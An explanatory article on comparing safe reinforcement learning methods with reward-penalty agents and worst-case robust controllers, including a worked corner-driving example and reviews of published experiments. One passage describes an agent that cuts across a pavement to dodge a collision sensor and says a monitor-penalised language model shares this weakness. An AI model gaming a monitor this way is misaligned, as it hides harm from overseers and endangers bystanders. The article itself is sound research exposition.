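# Choosing baselines for AI safety methods: reward-penalty agents and worst-case robust controllers

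## What a baseline tells us about a safety method

A baseline is a method that researchers compare with a new one by running both on the same task. In AI safety, the new method is usually meant to reduce failures, which are events the designers want never to happen, such as collisions. How good the new method looks depends heavily on the baseline, and two baselines are especially informative. A reward-penalty agent is an ordinary learning agent that loses a fixed amount of reward at each failure. A worst-case robust controller follows a fixed rule, which its designers chose to perform best under the worst conditions they were willing to consider. Most of the evidence about both comes from simulated robots and vehicles, where crashes do no real damage and are easy to count.

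### Agents, policies and failures

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) divides the process into time steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The rewards over a run add up to the return, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the agent and the environment.

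Nothing in this loop deals with safety directly. If a driving agent earns reward only for progress, a collision affects its training only through the progress the agent loses. A safety method may add a reward penalty for failures, a limit on them, or a filter between the policy and the motors that replaces dangerous actions. These additions differ a lot in how much assurance they provide, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. At the strongest level, the system is guaranteed to keep its safety constraints at every step. At the middle level, it keeps them with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, the method only encourages safe behaviour, for instance by penalising violations.

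It also matters when the failures happen. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez build their definition of safe reinforcement learning on an older one, which refers to respecting constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Respecting constraints during learning is a very different demand from respecting them during deployment. A car trained in simulation can hit a wall ten thousand times without harming anyone, so long as the finished policy drives well, but a car that learns on a real road has to avoid crashes while it is still learning.

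In *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) study an agent that first trains in source environments, such as a simulator, where failures are harmless, and then adapts to a target environment where failures have serious consequences. Evaluations of such methods should compare failures in the target environment, including those that occur during adaptation.

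Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI researchers published in 2019, measures safety during training separately from safety afterward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the final policy's return, its safety cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They also point out that ordinary agents can lower this average only so far, because an agent that builds no model of its environment and stores no past experience has to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

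### A limit on failures, in one formula

Constrained reinforcement learning is the standard way to write a safety requirement separately from the task. The designer defines a cost alongside the reward and sets a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, and r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. In Safety Gym the cost is 1 when the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The limit d has to be chosen by a person. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected failure cost is at most d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its agent the same goal and adds a common difficulty, which is that the agent does not know in advance how its actions change the state.

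The formula is more permissive than the word "constraint" suggests. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with d = 25, so an agent could act unsafely for 25 steps of every episode and still satisfy the requirement. The limit applies to the average across episodes, so an agent with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, and none in the other nine, also meets it exactly. Brunke and colleagues accordingly place limits on expected cost at the weakest of their three levels.

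The limit d has a more natural interpretation when a failure ends the episode, as a serious crash does. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of failure, and d is the failure rate that the designer will tolerate.

Results from Safety Gym show how much unsafe behavior a budget of 25 can still allow. One of the constrained agents used a Lagrangian method, which raises or lowers the penalty for costs during training until the agent meets the limit. Averaged over 18 environments, its final policy's excess over the limit was 2.6% of that of an agent that ignored costs, but its average cost over training was still about a quarter of the other agent's. The figures differ because the first counts only the excess over the limit, while the second counts every unsafe step, including permitted ones and early mistakes. A reader who saw only the first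 figure might think that the failures had nearly vanished.

### Safer than what?

Papers on safety methods often call a method "safer" without saying what it is safer than, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. *SAGE-LLM* (2026) presents a drone controller built on a language model and reports a safe rate of 99.73%. An agent with no safety constraints scored 90.57% on the same measure, so the new controller cut the unsafe rate by a factor of about 35. The best existing method in the comparison scored 98.29%, and against that the factor is about six. That is still a good result, and it is the relevant one for somebody who could already have used the existing method.

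Safety also has to be judged together with task completion, since a parked car never collides. In the same comparison, the unconstrained agent completed its task 92% of the time, the new controller 90%, and the best existing method 64%. Most of the new controller's advantage over the existing method in this comparison is in task completion.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Of two agents that keep it, one dominates if it does at least as well on both return and cost during training, and strictly better on one of them. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, which seems right, because an algorithm's author can't decide for everyone whether a little more reward justifies a few more failures.

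Researchers compare a new method with four kinds of thing, and each comparison supports a different conclusion.

A baseline agent that ignores safety is useful for checking the task. Ray and colleagues included such agents to show that their environments were not "trivially" safe, meaning that doing the task well did not already produce safe behaviour. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, and counted a policy as safe if its cost per episode stayed below 25. PPO, a common training algorithm that here ignored costs, was safe in three of the 24 settings. In two of those it also earned the highest reward of any safe agent, so the specialised safety methods gained nothing there. A safety method should at least beat an agent like this, but doing so leaves open whether a much simpler method would have done as well.

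A **simple alternative** is what a competent engineer would try first. In the same experiments, subtracting the costs from PPO's reward made it safe in 12 of the 24 settings, while a Lagrangian version was safe in 23. The Lagrangian method was therefore safe in 20 more settings than plain PPO but 11 more than the simple alternative, and only those 11 can count in favour of its added complexity. Tomilin and colleagues also note that it failed to reach high rewards. Sometimes the simple alternative is just to increase a single number, such as a penalty, far enough. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an obstacle-avoidance study, tested this alternative against its own redesigned reward by retraining an agent without the redesign, using collision penalties 25 and 50 times the original.

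Only a comparison with **a strong existing method** can support a claim of progress over the field, but it is hard to decide which methods count as strong. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty at every training update, beat Lagrangian methods in the paper that introduced it, but Ray and colleagues were surprised to find the reverse on Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere, and the method that most often earned the highest reward was safe in only 71% of settings. A method's published reputation is therefore a reason to include it in the comparison, but a poor substitute for running it.

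An **ablation** is the new method with one component removed. It shows what that component contributes, but not whether the whole method was worth building, because a method can outperform every reduced version of itself and still perform worse than a different method.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports several of these comparisons on one task. A simulated wheeled robot had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, but it was safe only within 1.8 metres of the centre, so following the path exactly meant leaving the safe lane. The paper's method first learns a backup policy that can bring the robot back to safety, then adds a layer that changes any action from which the backup could not recover. The robot stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes, with a typical sideways tracking error of 0.53 metres.

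The new method was safe in 100% of episodes, with an error of 0.53 metres. A reward-penalty agent with a low penalty had the same error but was safe in only 1.8% of episodes. An agent with a high penalty was also safe in 100% of episodes, but its caution led to a larger error of 1.11 metres. The new method is therefore safer than the low-penalty agent and more accurate than the high-penalty one. A paper that reported only the low-penalty comparison would have misled readers into thinking that penalties don't work.

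Another comparator, a learning method with a hand-built safety filter of the kind control engineers use, was also safe in every episode, but its error was 1.75 metres. When Yun and colleagues replaced their learned backup policy with a hand-designed one, safety stayed at 100% and the error rose to 0.97 metres. The learned backup therefore improved performance but was not the source of the safety. In a second ablation, on a simulated quadrotor, they removed the protective layer after training and the share of safe episodes fell to zero, which shows that the safety came from that layer.

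### What the two main baselines are for

A reward-penalty agent is a simple alternative to a new safety method. It is an ordinary learner with a penalty for failures that reflects how bad they are. Comparing the new method with this agent tests whether the penalty is enough. If the new method does no better, its additional machinery isn't justified on that task, even if it outperformed an agent that ignored failures. If it does better, something beyond the penalty is helping, although it may take an ablation to find out what.

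The worst-case robust controller comes from control engineering, where it is considered a strong existing method. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as finding one controller that is suitable for all disturbances within stated bounds and leaving it unchanged after the initial design. Such a controller is conservative, meaning it gives up task reward to stay safe under conditions that do not occur. They present learning as a way to reduce this conservatism, because data can narrow down which conditions the robot actually faces.

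Comparing a learning method with a robust controller directly tests whether learning improves on fixed caution. If the learning method is as safe as the controller and collects more reward, that is an argument for its added complexity. If the reward is the same, an engineer has good reason to prefer the fixed rule, because its behaviour is easier to check.

Comparing a new method with a reward-penalty agent doesn't replace comparing it with a worst-case robust controller, or vice versa. The method might beat a badly behaved penalty agent by a wide margin and still be no better than driving slowly everywhere. It might also collect more reward than a very cautious controller, but no more than an ordinary learner with a sensible penalty.

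### A car at a corner

A small example makes these comparisons concrete enough to calculate. A car approaches a corner. With probability 0.9 it is narrow and with probability 0.1 it is wide, and the driver does not know which. The driver can take the corner in a wide turn or a tight one:

| Choice | Narrow car (probability 0.9) | Wide car (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide turn | 6 | 6 |
| Tight turn | 10 | 0, with a collision |

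The wide turn is slow and never fails. The tight turn is quicker, but a wide car doesn't fit. Before choosing, the driver may test the car's width, for example by creeping past a post. The test reveals the width and never causes a failure, but it lowers the driver's score by 1.5.

In reinforcement learning terms, the width is a part of the state that the agent cannot observe, the turns and the test are its actions, and the final number is its return. The example is far simpler than any published experiment, but it involves a familiar choice. Zhang's project page for the 2020 work on cautious adaptation describes a driving agent that gave up reward to make a wider turn.

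The first agent ignores safety and has no test available. A wide turn gives it 6 points. A tight turn gives it 10 points 90% of the time and 0 when it collides, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. A collision only loses the agent the 10 points it would have earned, which is far too little to change its decision. It therefore takes the tight turn every time and collides at 10% of corners.

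## The reward-penalty agent

At the corner, a reward-penalty agent faces the same choice as the agent that ignores safety, but with an extra charge for collisions. Its designer replaces the reward r with

$$r' = r - \lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}$$

The indicator 1{failure} is 1 at steps where a failure happens and 0 at all other steps. The penalty weight λ is the reward the agent loses for each failure. The rest of the training stays the same, so this agent takes little work to build.

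Without the width test, the wide turn is still worth 6 because it never fails. The tight turn is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 − λ) = 9 − 0.1λ, which equals 6 when λ = 30. With a smaller penalty the agent always takes the tight turn and collides at 10% of corners, while with a larger one it always takes the wide turn and never collides. A penalty of 29 therefore produces the same behaviour as no penalty, and a penalty of 1,000 the same as 31.

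The threshold is the reward the agent gives up by being safe (3 points) divided by the resulting drop in failure probability (0.1). If only one car in a hundred were wide, the tight turn would earn 9.9 on average before penalties, and the threshold would rise to 3.9 / 0.01 = 390. The agent needs a larger penalty to avoid rarer failures, even though each collision is no worse.

Designers can therefore use λ in two ways. They can set it to match how bad a collision is. If a collision is as bad as losing 20 points, they set λ = 20, and the agent correctly takes the tight turn, which scores 7 points against 6. They can also raise λ until the collisions stop. An agent that collides at one corner in ten is behaving correctly under the first approach, but under the second its designers stopped raising λ too early.

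### Failure budgets

Suppose the designers will accept collisions at up to 5% of corners. The best policy within this limit takes the tight turn with 50% probability at each corner. It earns 7.5 points on average, before penalties, and collides at exactly 5% of corners.

No fixed penalty makes the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one. A driver who takes the tight turn with probability p has a penalised score of p(9 − 0.1λ) + (1 − p)6. For any given λ this is a straight line in p, so the score is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, where the driver always makes the same turn. The only exception is λ = 30, where the line is flat and every policy scores 6, including the one that collides at 10% of corners. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another simple problem in which no weighted combination of rewards induces the policy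 the designer wants.

Fixed penalties can do even worse where mixing is impossible. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, uses the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x with a fixed coefficient c. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x is higher than it needs to be. At c = 1 the two ends tie and π/6 is worse than both, whereas at the corner the right policy could at least tie with the others.

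### Letting the penalty move

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. After each round, it applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where J_c is the current policy's expected failure cost, d is the limit, and η is a step size. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

In the corner example with d = 0.05 and η = 80, λ starts at 0, and in each round the agent adopts the best turn for the current λ. The tight turn exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each round adds 4 to λ. After eight rounds λ is 32 and the agent switches to the wide turn. Its collision rate is now 0.05 below the limit, so λ drops to 28 and the agent switches back. From then on it alternates between the two turns, and its collision rate averages 5%, as the designers wanted.

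However, the agent collides at the full 10% rate for the first eight rounds. It also never follows the coin-tossing policy, so if training stops after any round, the designers get a car that always turns tight or always turns wide.

Real policies change more gradually than this, but the same problems appear in practice. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a lag in these methods that leads to unsafe behaviour while λ is small and too much caution once it has grown large. Their algorithm adds a correction whenever the agent exceeds its limit, so that the policy doesn't have to wait for λ to adjust. They also argue that fixed penalties need careful tuning to avoid either persistent violations or excessive caution.

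As a different remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ part of what the agent observes and keep updating it after training. At the corner, such an agent would keep alternating between the turns as λ moved above and below 30, so it would stay within the 5% limit on average.

### Constraints or fixed penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their reasons include the mathematics above and the effort of tuning, since it takes a full training run to find out what level of safety a coefficient will produce.

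One of their examples is a neural network in which at least half of the parameters must be zero. Finding a suitable penalty coefficient took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one. Another example is a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for a Lagrangian method. None of the coefficients hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian classifier reached 84% accuracy at the 70% limit, compared with 74% for the penalised classifier that came closest to the target. Adjusting the penalty during training added about 5% to the running time for the classifier and under 2% for the network with zeroed parameters.

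I wouldn't be fair to read the classifier result as proof that penalties cannot meet the target.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. Both examples also come from training on fixed datasets, where nothing crashes while the designer searches for the right setting.

Their remaining argument is about accountability, and it applies more easily to reinforcement learning. Anyone can check whether a stated limit is met, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. At the corner, changing λ from 31 to 29 raises the collision rate from zero to 10%, and few reviewers would notice the edit.

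The best argument for penalties is that some failures can be weighed against reward. Suppose a collision does damage worth 100 points. An agent with λ = 100 takes the wide turn and earns 6 points. An agent that collides as often as its 5% limit allows earns 7.5 points but does an average of 5 points of damage, which leaves 2.5. Here the penalty directly expressed what the designers cared about, while the limit was a poor guess at it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit quantities that people are willing to trade off, and limit their argument to requirements that people are not willing to trade off.

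Constrained methods also need tuning. The basic Lagrangian update fails to converge on Ramirez and colleagues' own cosine problem until they damp it, which adds another setting to choose. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) complain in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that Lagrangian methods require "intricate reward engineering and parameter tuning".

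Most of the criticism does not apply to a penalty based only on the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) squares this excess and multiplies it by a fixed weight β. At the corner, the best policy under such a penalty exceeds the 5% limit by 15/β. It collides at 6% of corners with β = 1,500 and at 5.1% with β = 15,000, so a fixed weight can now produce a policy very close to the coin-tossing one. The paper studies agents that explore as widely as possible within limits, and proves that the last policy its method produces is close to optimal and close to the limit. Many guarantees for competing methods cover only an average over training, like the alternating driver's 5%. The drawback of this penalty is that the designer has to estimate the policy's overall failure rate, rather than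 just subtract a number at each crash.

The choice of baseline depends on how the new method's designers specified its treatment of failures. If they set a failure limit above zero, a Lagrangian agent with the same limit is the closer match. If they set a penalty for failures, or required that there be none, a fixed-penalty agent is a reasonable baseline.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Mixtures cause no trouble when the limit is zero. The best collision-free policy at the corner is the wide turn, and every λ above 30 selects it. The remaining question is how large the penalty must be in problems where nobody can list all the policies.

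Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, answer this for agents that plan with a model of their environment. They note that a car crash can become unavoidable before it happens, because the car is going too fast to stop. They assume that failure follows within H* steps of reaching such an irrecoverable state. After a failure, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step forever.

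An agent that takes an unsafe action can then collect at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −C for ever. An agent that stays safe collects at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Safe actions are always better if the second total exceeds the first, which happens when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. Discounting makes a distant failure look small, so the penalty has to grow exponentially to make up for it.

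The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that engineers have specified which states are violations, and that the agent finds the optimal policy. If the agent plans with a learned model, the model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. Even then, the guarantee covers only states where some action looks good enough under the model's most pessimistic predictions.

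The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested relaxes some of this. It looks 10 steps ahead and averages over its models' predictions, because planning for the worst prediction was too conservative and harmed exploration. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. It earned similar or higher returns than model-free safety methods, with a fraction of the violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. These results are good evidence for the method, but they don't test the theorem.

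Thomas and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, an extension of the argument to random environments. The required penalty is then calculated by dividing by the gap between the discounted failure probabilities of unsafe and safe actions, so it grows without limit as that gap shrinks towards zero. The threshold of 30 at the corner came from the same kind of division.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy safe, where a safe policy is one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They bound it using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last. The controllability C (unrelated to the C in the previous formula) is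 the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of failure. A sufficient penalty is

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

The agent can gain at most R_max − R_min at each of D steps by taking a risk, and the bound divides this total gain by C to account for how rarely the risk may end in failure. At the corner, rewards range from 0 to 10, the episode lasts one step, and the two turns differ by 0.1 in failure probability, so the bound is 100. This is more than three times the actual threshold because the bound must also cover tasks that reward the tight turn much more heavily. Finding the exact Minmax penalty is harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

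Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent estimate a penalty as it learns. A state's value is the return the agent expects from that state onward. In the version of the algorithm in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune, so it is an attractive baseline for anyone who worries about choosing λ badly.

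The rule can adapt to danger because the penalty feeds back into the estimates. States next to a hazard lose value once failures there are heavily penalized, which widens the gap and raises the penalty further. In the corner example, however, the driver makes a decision in only one state, and that state's value starts between 0 and 10. If the estimates are accurate, the penalty will be at most about 10, the tight turn will still be worth 8, and the agent will keep colliding. Noisy estimates might push the penalty higher, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will reach 30.

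The experiments are more encouraging. In a grid world with a lava pit, the researchers varied the chance that the agent would slip and move at random. Without slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough to keep the agent out of the lava while it still earned high returns. With more slipping, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer path around the lava. Its failure rate still rose because it started beside the pit and no policy could avoid every accident. Fixed penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and very large ones slowed learning.

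The team also tested the rule on a Safety Gym navigation task in which touching a hazard ended the episode. They added it to TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared the result with plain TRPO, a Lagrangian version and Constrained Policy Optimization. The last two had a cost limit of zero. All three comparison methods had high returns but kept failing fairly often. The Minmax agent failed far less often but had lower returns, partly because it took cautious detours and the task rewarded all movement towards the goal.

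This is a useful counterexample to the idea that constrained methods are always safer than penalties. It is also a hard test for the Lagrangian method, because with d = 0 its update can raise λ but never lower it. The comparison is weak evidence about tasks where some failures are acceptable. The theory covers only failures that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, so a broken vase counts as much as an injured child.

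### Penalties for exceeding a budget

A finite penalty can also enforce a budget above zero if the agent's state includes how much of the budget it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises only the runs that exceed the budget. Every optimal policy then satisfies the original constraint if λ is above a certain finite value.

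However, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still earn less reward than the constraint allows. A single collision has a cost of 1, far above a budget of 0.05, so a large penalty of this kind makes the driver at our corner take the wide turn every time. This policy stays within the limit but earns 6, when 7.5 was possible.

Some researchers go further and make the penalty infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this, aiming to keep every run within its budget with probability one. The paper's own method instead uses a bounded change to the reward, because its mathematical guarantees require the agent's value estimates to stay bounded.

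### What no penalty can fix

All of these results describe the optimal policy for an agent that already knows what its actions lead to, but the agent first has to learn this. If it trains only in narrow cars, it never collides, so the penalty never applies and the tight turn earns 10 points whether λ is 30 or 30 million.

This is why ordinary agents have to fail during training, as Ray and colleagues pointed out. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) observe in *Safe-support Q-learning* that most safe reinforcement learning methods also let the agent explore unsafe states while it trains. They instead collect experience with a policy that already stays within a safe set, so somebody has to supply that policy.

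An agent can use a model to predict some of these failures instead of experiencing them. Thomas and colleagues' agent can avoid a crash that its model predicts, provided the model is right about the crash. *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on the agent's beliefs instead. The agent considers a very large negative reward possible, although the true rewards are never below zero. After a long period of high rewards, it becomes wary of unfamiliar plans that could plausibly lead to that loss, and it hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted value falls too low. It can therefore be cautious about a loss it has never experienced, but this caution comes from its prior beliefs and the mentor, which an ordinary reward-penalty agent lacks.

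Rare failures are hard to learn from even when the agent encounters them. Suppose that one car in 10,000 is wide. The threshold for λ is then about 40,000, and an agent that takes 10,000 tight turns still has a 37% chance of never seeing a collision. Most of its rewards are 10, with an occasional loss of 40,000, so the standard deviation is about 400 per turn. The agent has to detect a difference of a few points in the average reward despite that noise. A larger λ increases the average loss and the noise in the same proportion, so the agent needs roughly as many collisions as before to learn how much they lower the average reward.

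The penalty applies only to failures that somebody has defined and a detector has recognised. Suppose the driver can also cut across the pavement, which earns 8 points and endangers pedestrians but never triggers the collision sensor. Without a penalty, the agent takes the tight turn, which earns 9 points. Once λ exceeds 10, it drives across the pavement instead, and raising λ further will not stop it. The recorded collision rate falls to zero, so the penalty appears to work in an evaluation that relies on the same sensor. A penalty that a monitor assigns to a language model's outputs has the same weakness.

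## What experiments with penalty baselines have found

Researchers who have compared penalty agents with new safety methods report very different results. In some trials, the penalty agent kept failing at every setting they tried. In others, it performed nearly as well as the new method. The trials also differ in whether they penalized touching an obstacle, coming near one, or leaning over, and this choice matters about as much as the size of the penalty.

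### Trials where the penalty fell short

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reported the most lopsided result in an early trial, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They wanted an agent that never broke its limits, even while learning. In two of the four simulated tasks they built, a ball chased a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship flew to a target between walls. Crossing a boundary or touching a wall ended the episode.

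Their method puts a safety layer between the policy and the environment. A small neural network predicts how an action will change a safety reading, such as the ball's position. If the predicted reading is over its limit, the layer replaces the action with the closest one that keeps the reading at the limit:

$$a' = a - \max\Big(0,\ \frac{c + g^\top a - C}{g^\top g}\Big)\, g$$

Here a is the policy's action, c is the current reading, C is the limit, and g is the network's estimate of how strongly the reading responds to the action. Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, g is 0.1, and the policy picks a speed of 1. The ball would end the step at 0.95, so the layer cuts the speed to 0.5 and the ball stops at 0.9 instead. The formula assumes that at most one limit constrains the agent's action at a time.

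The baseline was the same learner without the layer. Its reward dropped to −1 in the ball tasks, or −1,000 in the spaceship tasks, whenever it came within a chosen distance of a boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six distances on each task and kept the best. For each distance, they did ten complete training runs with different random numbers (seeds). After every training episode they ran a test episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

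With the safety layer, no test episode ended in a violation in any of the 40 runs. The penalty agent had violations in a significant share of episodes at all six distances, and no single distance was best in all four tasks. In the ball tasks, the penalty agent did better than an agent with no safety measure. In the spaceship tasks it did worse, finishing with large negative returns.

The comparison puts penalties at an unnecessary disadvantage because the researchers tuned the distance at which the penalty applied but not its size. A spaceship earned 1,000 points once, on reaching the target, but could lose 1,000 at every step it spent near a wall. A few steps near a wall could therefore outweigh the reward for the whole task, and the researchers didn't test whether a penalty of 10 or 100 would have worked better. The safety layer also had an advantage because its network had already trained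 on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and the count of zero violations excludes any that occurred in those episodes. The result is still good evidence that this kind of penalty can't prevent violations during learning.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Zivi Hao varied the size of the penalty. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal behind two pillars, and its policy did not observe their width or exact position. Hao trained the policy with pillars of 3 cm radius and tested it with radii up to 5.5 cm. The arm lost 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar, but it could pass straight through and still collect a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal.

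Hao's method adds a proximity penalty, which begins 8 cm from the pillar's surface and rises as the arm gets closer. At 4 cm it is 0.375 points per step, more than the original collision penalty. As an alternative, Hao removed the proximity penalty and raised the collision penalty to 5 and then to 10. The table gives the arm's smallest clearance from the pillars at the training radius, and the share of episodes in which it reached the goal without a collision.

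| Reward | Runs | Clearance | Safe success, 3 cm | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 with proximity charge | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the penalty by 25 changed almost nothing. Multiplying it by 50 cut collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0% and gave the arm more clearance. But with the widest pillars, only two of the ten runs with this larger penalty succeeded safely in at least half of their episodes, compared with all 30 runs with the proximity charge.

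A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, whether the arm is 1 mm or 10 cm away. Every step also carries a small penalty, so the best path skims the pillar's surface. A larger collision penalty further discourages contact with a 3 cm pillar, which the arm mostly avoided already. However, the pillars drifted by up to 15 mm during an episode, which may be why a large collision penalty produced about 17 mm of clearance.

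Hao cautions that the experiment covered only two larger penalties, so a still larger one might produce the margin, although a very large penalty might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Hao also ran no constrained method, such as a Lagrangian one, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The winning method also uses a fixed penalty that the designer subtracts from the reward, but this penalty starts further from the pillars. The experiment therefore shows that where a penalty applies can matter more than its size, and it is weak evidence against penalties in general. A flat collision penalty that began 2.5 cm outside each pillar would have been an informative extra baseline, since it would have covered every radius in the test. The proximity penalty also made the arm's path about 19% longer, and by the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of episodes, compared with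 99.0% without the penalty.

The third trial is closer to a draw. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving the region. At test time, a safety filter checked every agent's commands against a model of the drone and corrected any that could lead to a violation.

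The researchers proposed keeping the filter on during training too. Their agent lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The penalty agents trained without the filter and lost β points at every step that broke a limit, on a task where a perfect step earned 1 point. The researchers tried β = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with five seeds for each value, and report that training did not converge for any larger β.

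The agents trained with the four penalty settings scored 200, 208, 210 and 199 out of a possible 250 points. The best agent trained with the filter scored 214, less than 2% above the best penalty agent. The standard deviation within each group was about 14 points. A well-chosen penalty therefore gave almost as good a final performance as the new method.

During training, the drone trained with a penalty was in violation for 67% of steps at β = 0.1, the best setting, and for about 75% at β = 1, so a larger penalty did not reliably reduce violations. Agents trained with the filter were in violation for about 0.2% of steps. They also needed fewer steps to learn, although each step took four or five times as long to compute.

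Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained agents for a physical drone on a simpler flight. The penalty agent with β = 1 scored 312 out of 375, compared with 316 for the best agent trained with the filter and 264 for an agent with no penalty. The same value of β had given the lowest score in the earlier simulation, so a designer would have had no particular reason to expect the best setting for one flight to work on the other.

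The filter is worth having when training happens on a physical drone, where an agent that spends two thirds of its training outside its limits is of no use. In a simulator, the penalty agent is the easier choice because it needs no filter while it learns. Agents trained with the filter can come to depend on it. When the researchers switched it off, the score of the best of these agents fell from 214 to 31, while the penalty agent with β = 0.1 scored 222 but broke its limits.

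### Trials where a simple penalty did well

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) argues against tuning fixed penalties but reports one of the best results for one. The researchers trained a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot to walk. It earned reward for forward speed and lost reward for tilting sideways or lengthwise, with a limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) on each tilt. They chose the fixed penalty weight by grid search, training with a range of values and keeping one that gave high reward and few violations.

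With that weight, the robot broke its limits three times in 25,000 training steps and learned to walk at about 0.3 metres per second. A robot with no tilt penalty reached 0.6 metres per second but tilted by more than 30 degrees. The fixed penalty also led to far fewer violations than a Lagrangian method, whose robot tilted by about 20 degrees. The fixed penalty roughly matched CRPO, which had no violations and about the same walking speed. CRPO is an adaptive method that optimizes only the constraint, and not the task reward, whenever the agent exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance.

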